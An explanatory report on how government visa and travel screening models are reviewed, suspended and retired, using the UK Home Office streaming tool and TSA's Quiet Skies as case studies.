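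On the first day of a coup abroad, UK visa officers can order extra checks on individual applicants, and managers can email a warning. They can't add that country's nationality to a profile unless it is already on the minister's list, and the statistics behind the list haven't changed yet. Nobody has to revise a profile that day. Officials must review one early if a new trend appears, but the coup has not yet produced a trend in the visa data.

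In Canada, the Director General could approve a new rule that sends every application from the affected country to an officer, but the directive doesn't require it. Without such a rule, the model keeps approving Tier 1 applicants. Officers have little scope to reopen those approvals, and news about a whole country probably wouldn't be reason enough.

On the first day, the clearest duty is under ETIAS, where member states must revise their risk analyses early if they judge that new information requires it. The Central Unit could also change an indicator after consulting its advisory board, but only for risks the Commission has already specified. A new indicator would mainly affect new applicants, because an authorisation normally lasts three years and many of Nadia's compatriots could travel on the ones they already have.

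By day 30, the UK has had a month of daily asylum updates and has probably held two of its fortnightly meetings on the tool. The Central Risk team may have enough claims to propose a profile, though most will come from people who received their visas before the coup and so will be weak evidence about new applicants. Before anyone can use the profile, a director must approve the equality assessment and, if the nationality is not yet listed, a minister must also act.

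A month of Canada's blind checks on Tier 1 cases would show whether officers have begun to disagree with the model. Someone must monitor outcomes on a schedule, but it could be monthly or yearly.

The EU's border register can't yet show whether new arrivals are overstaying, because visitors may stay for 90 days and someone who landed on the day of the coup has two months left. A state that wants an indicator of illegal immigration would have to use other figures, such as refusals at the border.

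The differences are larger by day 180 after the coup. By then, the Commission must have reviewed the specific risks, and each member state its own analysis, at least once. The register also has overstay data on people who arrived in the first three months. But a review held on day 5 would satisfy the rule, even though it would have had almost no data to examine.

In the UK, a profile that officials adopted on day 1 is now due for its first review. An unchanged profile that they last reviewed the day before the coup isn't due for another six months. If officials met their twice-yearly target, they have also refreshed the nationality list once, but a refresh on day 20 would have missed nearly all the new claims. Canada still has no deadline for retraining the model or rewriting a rule. Visitors there can usually stay for six months, so people who arrived after the coup are only now beginning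 to overstay.

Outsiders would not know whether anyone had acted, because the UK's nationality list, Canada's rules and the ETIAS indicators are all secret. A country's figures could also look the same whether officials had decided to leave a rule alone or had forgotten about it.

Reviewers might conclude on day 180 that a strict rule adopted on day 30 was a mistake. In the UK, a visitor refused under that rule can usually appeal only on human rights grounds, or else apply again and pay another fee. In Canada she can go to the Federal Court, and under ETIAS she can appeal in the country that refused her. In all three systems she has to challenge the decision without knowing about the rule, and none of them clearly requires an official to look for the other people the rule affected.

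## Suspending and retiring a screening model

Officials can fix most faults in a screening model by rewriting a rule or retraining it on newer cases. They have to retire a rule, or the whole model, when an update wouldn't fix the fault.

### When an update is not enough

Sometimes a department has trained its model to predict the wrong outcome. If it decides that asylum claims should not count as an adverse outcome, updating the model with newer data on claims won't help, because that only makes the model better at predicting them. The department has to choose another outcome and build a new model.

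Sometimes there is too little new data to update a model. Suppose the UK visa centre in Nadia's country closes after a coup, and 30 people a year apply from a neighbouring country instead of 3,000 from home. If 2% of them have an adverse outcome, officials should expect fewer than two cases in three years, which is too few to show whether the rate has doubled. Plentiful data can be just as useless if the model's own routing produced much of it, because retraining then repeats the old pattern.

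A court ruling or a new law can remove the legal basis for a screening rule, however accurate the rule is. A UK profile also loses its legal basis when its nationality is no longer on the minister's list.

The hardest decision is whether to suspend a model whose harm nobody can measure, for instance because the department never recorded which rule matched which applicant. Critics can argue that a government shouldn't subject people to a rule it can't justify, and officials can reply that they would lose useful tools merely because of poor records. The decision depends mostly on how bad a missed case would be. If a rule screens for overstaying, it is reasonable to suspend it and restore it if better records later support it. If it screens for a credible threat of attack, officials might keep it for a fixed period while they collect the missing evidence.

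### Deleting a profile or withdrawing the model

When officials delete one profile, the rest of the tool keeps working. Staff at Nadia's hospital would go on to the tool's other tests. At the monthly meetings Neal describes, UK visa staff are supposed to look for profiles to delete.

Withdrawing the whole model makes sense when its rules share a fault, such as a biased nationality list that affects every rating. Officials are more likely to have to withdraw a learned model, because they can't always find one part to delete. If they remove nationality from the inputs and retrain, the model may use place of birth instead. Officials should therefore compare the results for each nationality after the change, because an unjustified gap would mean the fault is still there.

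### The UK streaming tool

From 2015 the Home Office's Streaming Tool rated visa applications red, amber or green. In its reply to an inspection that ended in August 2019, the Home Office described three inputs: the nationality list that a minister had authorised, risk data from Immigration Intelligence, and local attributes. Visa managers and intelligence staff agreed the local attributes at joint meetings and recorded them in a decision log, which a regional manager signed off.

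A listed nationality led automatically to a red rating, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). Other nationalities could still contribute to a red or amber rating. The Home Office said it applied the list only in combination with other criteria, but it kept the weights secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a listed nationality was enough by itself for a red rating.

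An officer was supposed to spend more time on a red application, and had to justify the decision to a more senior officer if they granted it. About 99.5% of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59% of red ones.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, challenged the tool with the help of Foxglove, a group that brings legal cases about technology. EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications* dates the legal action to October 2017. The claimants filed for judicial review in June 2020, according to Trendall's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020).

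They argued that the tool discriminated by race, which in equality law includes nationality. They also argued that the ratings influenced decisions, which the minister's authorisation did not cover. They called the tool irrational because visa refusals counted as "adverse events" that could keep a nationality on the list, and they said the Home Office had not carried out a required data protection assessment.

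As with the Dutch tracks, the gap in grant rates is only weak evidence that ratings influenced decisions. The rule about senior officers is better evidence, because busy staff will probably choose an outcome less often if it takes extra work to justify. A Home Office manager later told Neal's inspectors that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue".

Earlier inspectors were more cautious. According to the claimants, as reported by UK Human Rights Blog, the chief inspector found in 2017 that the tool had become "a de facto decision-making tool". Neal, a later chief inspector, describes that finding as a concern that it might become one. A further inspection, which EIN quotes, found that officers did not refuse red applications automatically. The inspectors were less sure that officers assessed every green application on its merits, given the daily targets and a grant rate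 near 100%. If they did not, the tool may also have let officers approve risky applications too easily, especially from a country whose conditions had recently worsened.

In June 2019 the immigration minister, Caroline Nokes, told Parliament that the Home Office regularly updated the tool with immigration data. If those data included refusals that the tool's ratings had helped to cause, each update would have strengthened the bias instead of fixing the tool. The Home Office said the tool did not use artificial intelligence, but the bias could grow this way without it.

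The Home Office's main defence was that people made the decisions. In a Commons debate published by Parallel Parliament (2019), the Labour MP Chi Onwurah called this a ridiculous justification for an algorithm. But a tool can usefully allocate officers' time without deciding anything, so the real question was whether the ratings did more than that. The department would not publish the details that might have settled this, saying applicants could use them to manipulate the system and that naming the listed nationalities would damage relations with other countries.

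### How the tool ended

Government lawyers wrote to the claimants on 3 August 2020, agreeing to suspend the tool while the Home Office redesigned it. Malhotra gives that date for the end of the system. The Home Office sent staff the instruction on 6 August, and the suspension was due to take effect on 7 August. Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020) gives this last date.

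JCWI said that the decision "effectively concedes the claim". The Home Office rejected the allegations. According to Trendall, its lawyers said that it had for some time been considering how the tool worked. They also said that low numbers of applications during the pandemic made it a good time for a redesign. Officials later told Neal's inspectors, too, that it was an opportune time to replace the tool. The case never reached a hearing, so no court decided whether the tool was lawful.

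Both explanations are probably true. The pandemic made withdrawal easier, but the department announced it only after the claimants had gone to court, and senior managers acknowledged to Neal's team that the challenge had made them reconsider their approach. Routine oversight had less effect. The Home Office didn't withdraw the tool after the 2017 warning. After the later inspection, it accepted a recommendation to set up an auditable review of all three ratings, which would have kept the tool in use.

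One hint that officials were already retiring the tool comes from the lawyers' letter, which said that the Home Office had stopped using it for many types of application, leaving mainly visit visas and a few smaller routes. Trendall does not report why. Internal reviews may have led to those withdrawals, but if the legal action really began in 2017, the prospect of a court case may have contributed too.

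### Quiet Skies

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs security at US airports, started Quiet Skies in 2012 to find passengers who might be dangerous but were not on a terrorist watchlist. The programme flagged people because of their travel patterns, and airlines put a code on their boarding passes so that officers would search these passengers more thoroughly (Los Angeles Times, *TSA program kept surveilling some travelers without reason, audit finds*, 2020). From March 2018, armed federal air marshals also observed flagged passengers at airports and on flights, noting behaviour such as sweating, fidgeting and staring.

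In November 2020 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, criticised the programme in an audit. HSToday reports that TSA had planned quarterly reviews of the intelligence behind each rule, but had set no goals that would show whether the programme reduced risk. No central office managed the passenger data, and staff had not documented oversight meetings as required. The air marshals' surveillance had also violated TSA's privacy guidance until the agency rewrote it in April 2019.

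Software faults in 2017 and 2018 left some people on the list after TSA should have removed them. Other flagged passengers received no extra search because airlines had left the code off their boarding passes. These were mainly management failures, and they do not prove that the rules flagged the wrong people.

TSA's head, David Pekoske, replied that 58 people whom the programme had flagged between 2014 and 2020 were later added to the government's watchlist. He said this made flagged passengers about 30 times more likely than random ones to pose a high risk. That is some evidence that the rules worked, but the risk could still be very low. If one random passenger in 100,000 belonged on the watchlist, about one in 3,300 flagged passengers would. Some of the 58 may also have been added because the surveillance produced reports about them that nobody wrote about other passengers.

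TSA disputed the auditors' conclusions but accepted both their recommendations. It promised an oversight council, written procedures and checks on its data, all by the end of 2021. Groups including the American Civil Liberties Union wanted the Quiet Skies programme closed instead. Senator Roger Wicker asked how TSA would measure the programme's effectiveness, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Sends Letter to TSA Administrator on Quiet Skies Program*.

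Quiet Skies continued for another four and a half years. On 5 June 2025 the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, announced its end. The Washington Examiner quotes her as saying it cost roughly $200 million a year and had never stopped a terrorist attack. She also accused the Biden administration of using it against political opponents and to benefit friends.

The charge that Quiet Skies was used for political ends is disputed. Senator Rand Paul said that air marshals had watched Tulsi Gabbard, a former congresswoman who later became director of national intelligence, on at least five domestic flights (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Chairman Paul Brings to Light Biden’s Quiet Skies Weaponization*, 2025). Representative Bennie Thompson replied that the system had selected her automatically and had worked the same way under both parties (House Homeland Security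 Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics*, 2025).

Noem's point about attacks proves little, because attacks on aircraft are so rare that even an excellent programme might never stop one. But TSA had failed to choose a better measure in 2012, so it had no good evidence to answer her.

HSToday reports that TSA's intelligence work on Quiet Skies cost about $1.2 million in total over its first six years. If this figure and the later one are both right, most of the later cost probably came from having air marshals follow passengers. This suggests that TSA could have ended the surveillance by air marshals and kept the extra searches while it tested whether the rules worked.

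Exemptions may also have kept faults in the rules from being noticed. The House Oversight Committee (2025) described secret exclusion lists of foreign dignitaries, athletes and some journalists. Like an override, an exemption leaves the rule unchanged, and the people best placed to complain about the rule no longer have a reason to once they are exempt.

### Whether routine review can end a system

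Quiet Skies ended for political reasons, and the streaming tool ended because of litigation, with the pandemic contributing. Routine review alone did not end either one. Officials and auditors had identified serious problems years earlier, but they recommended managing the systems better.

These two cases show that a model can stay in use for years after a critical inspection if nobody has decided in advance what finding would end its use. They don't show how often routine review leads to a withdrawal. Such withdrawals may be common, but a department that drops a model after an annual review has little reason to tell anyone, whereas lawsuits and ministers' announcements make news.

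As with a scenario-driven rule, a department could decide at the start when to suspend a model. For example, it might agree to suspend the model if it can't show after two years that flagged applicants have more adverse outcomes than similar applicants who weren't flagged.

### A fallback and the staff to run it

As a fallback, the Home Office had staff read each form and check four criteria: recent travel, trip cost (no more than 10% of annual income), employment and length of stay. Applicants who met three of the four took the lighter route.

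The fallback ignored nationality, but conditions in an applicant's country could still affect the result. Nadia has never travelled, so she would need all three of the other attributes. If her trip costs 6% of her annual income and her currency then loses three quarters of its value, the trip will cost 24%. She would then have only two attributes, and her case would become complex. The same would happen to many other applicants from her country, although no rule mentions the country.

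Officials also need to work out how many staff a fallback requires. Neal reports daily targets of 40 to 50 applications for administrative officers and 25 for executive officers. Suppose 1,000 applications arrive each day and half are non-complex. The department needs about 11 administrative officers for the non-complex cases, at 45 a day each, and 20 executive officers for the rest. If it switches off the tool and treats every case as complex, it needs 40 executive officers. Total staffing rises by less than a third, but the number of executive officers doubles, and they take longer to train than administrative officers.

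The Home Office avoided this problem at first because few people were travelling. It began to automate the sorting again in November 2021, before demand returned, but still missed its published service standards through most of 2021 and 2022. Managers blamed slow recruitment. A department that has to suspend a model in a busy summer won't have the quiet months the Home Office had, so it should test its fallback in advance on a day's real applications.

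A fallback needs an end date. The Home Office committed to finishing its redesign by 30 October 2020. The revised policy came exactly a year later, and the department kept calling the system "interim" until April 2023. Neal found no explanation of how long the interim stage was meant to last.

### Pending and past cases

On the day a model is switched off, some applications will already have a rating but no decision. If 1,000 applications arrive each working day and take ten working days on average, there will be about 10,000 of them. Staff should sort these applications again under the fallback and hide the old rating from the officer, who might otherwise still treat a red file as suspect.

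Past refusals are harder to correct. Trendall's account, Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* and Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020) all cover the UK's withdrawal of its visa algorithm. They describe changes for future applicants but don't mention any plan to reopen old decisions.

Rereading every file may be impractical, so a department could begin with a random sample. Suppose a retired model contributed to 2,000 refusals, and reviewers find that 20 of a sample of 200 were unjustified. The best estimate is then 200 unjustified refusals, with a plausible range of about 130 to 300. At that rate, the department should either reread the remaining files or invite all 2,000 people to apply again without a fee. A free application is often more useful than an apology, although it can't help someone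 who has already missed the event they wanted to travel for, such as a funeral.

The department should also correct its records, because old refusals affect later decisions. Neal reports that a manager must review an application if the applicant has had a refusal in the previous two years. If officers wrongly refused someone a month before the department retired a model, that person could still face this review almost two years after the model's retirement. The department should also remove unjustified refusals from the figures that officials use to decide which nationalities to examine more closely.

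None of this is possible if the department deletes the model and its logs together. It should keep each version of the rules, the dates of use, the approvals, and a record of which rule matched each case. Because these files contain personal data, it should restrict access to them and delete them once the time for appeals and audits has passed. Demands for records can arrive soon after a system ends. Less than three weeks after Noem announced the end of Quiet Skies, the House Oversight Committee asked for documents about the program going back to January 2021 and allowed two weeks for the reply.

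### Checking that the old rules have gone

Closing a programme doesn't necessarily retire its rules. Noem said that TSA would maintain its critical vetting functions, and Paul warned against bringing Quiet Skies back under another name. To check whether the rules are still in use, an auditor would need to compare them with those running elsewhere in the agency.

In Britain, the government's lawyers had said that the interim system would ignore nationality. In October 2021, almost 15 months after the suspension, the Home Office reintroduced a nationality list for routing visitor applications. The old list could count any visa refusal, while the new one used asylum claims and refusals for deception. The Home Office had also promised to assess how any new system would affect equality and to disclose the assessments. The narrower criteria weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it, because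 closer examination also finds more deception. Managers told Neal's inspectors that in the long term they planned to use the Immigration Rules to permit closer scrutiny of some nationalities.

A department can check a replacement by running old cases through it. On the day in 2022 that Neal examined, the new UK tool, CARS, initially routed about 42% of applications as complex. Suppose it also routed as complex 85% of the people whom the old tool had rated red because of their nationality. The replacement might be detecting a real risk, or it might be reproducing the old nationality rule through travel history or income. Reviewers could find out by removing one factor at a time and checking which removal moves these applicants to the lighter route.

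Reviewers also have to look outside the software, since staff can keep an old rule in unofficial notebooks and local lists like those Neal's inspectors found. They could start with the streaming tool's decision log, which recorded the local attributes that managers had approved, and search current guidance and spreadsheets for each one. They should also check other databases for flags that the old model attached to individuals, because switching off a rule doesn't remove them.
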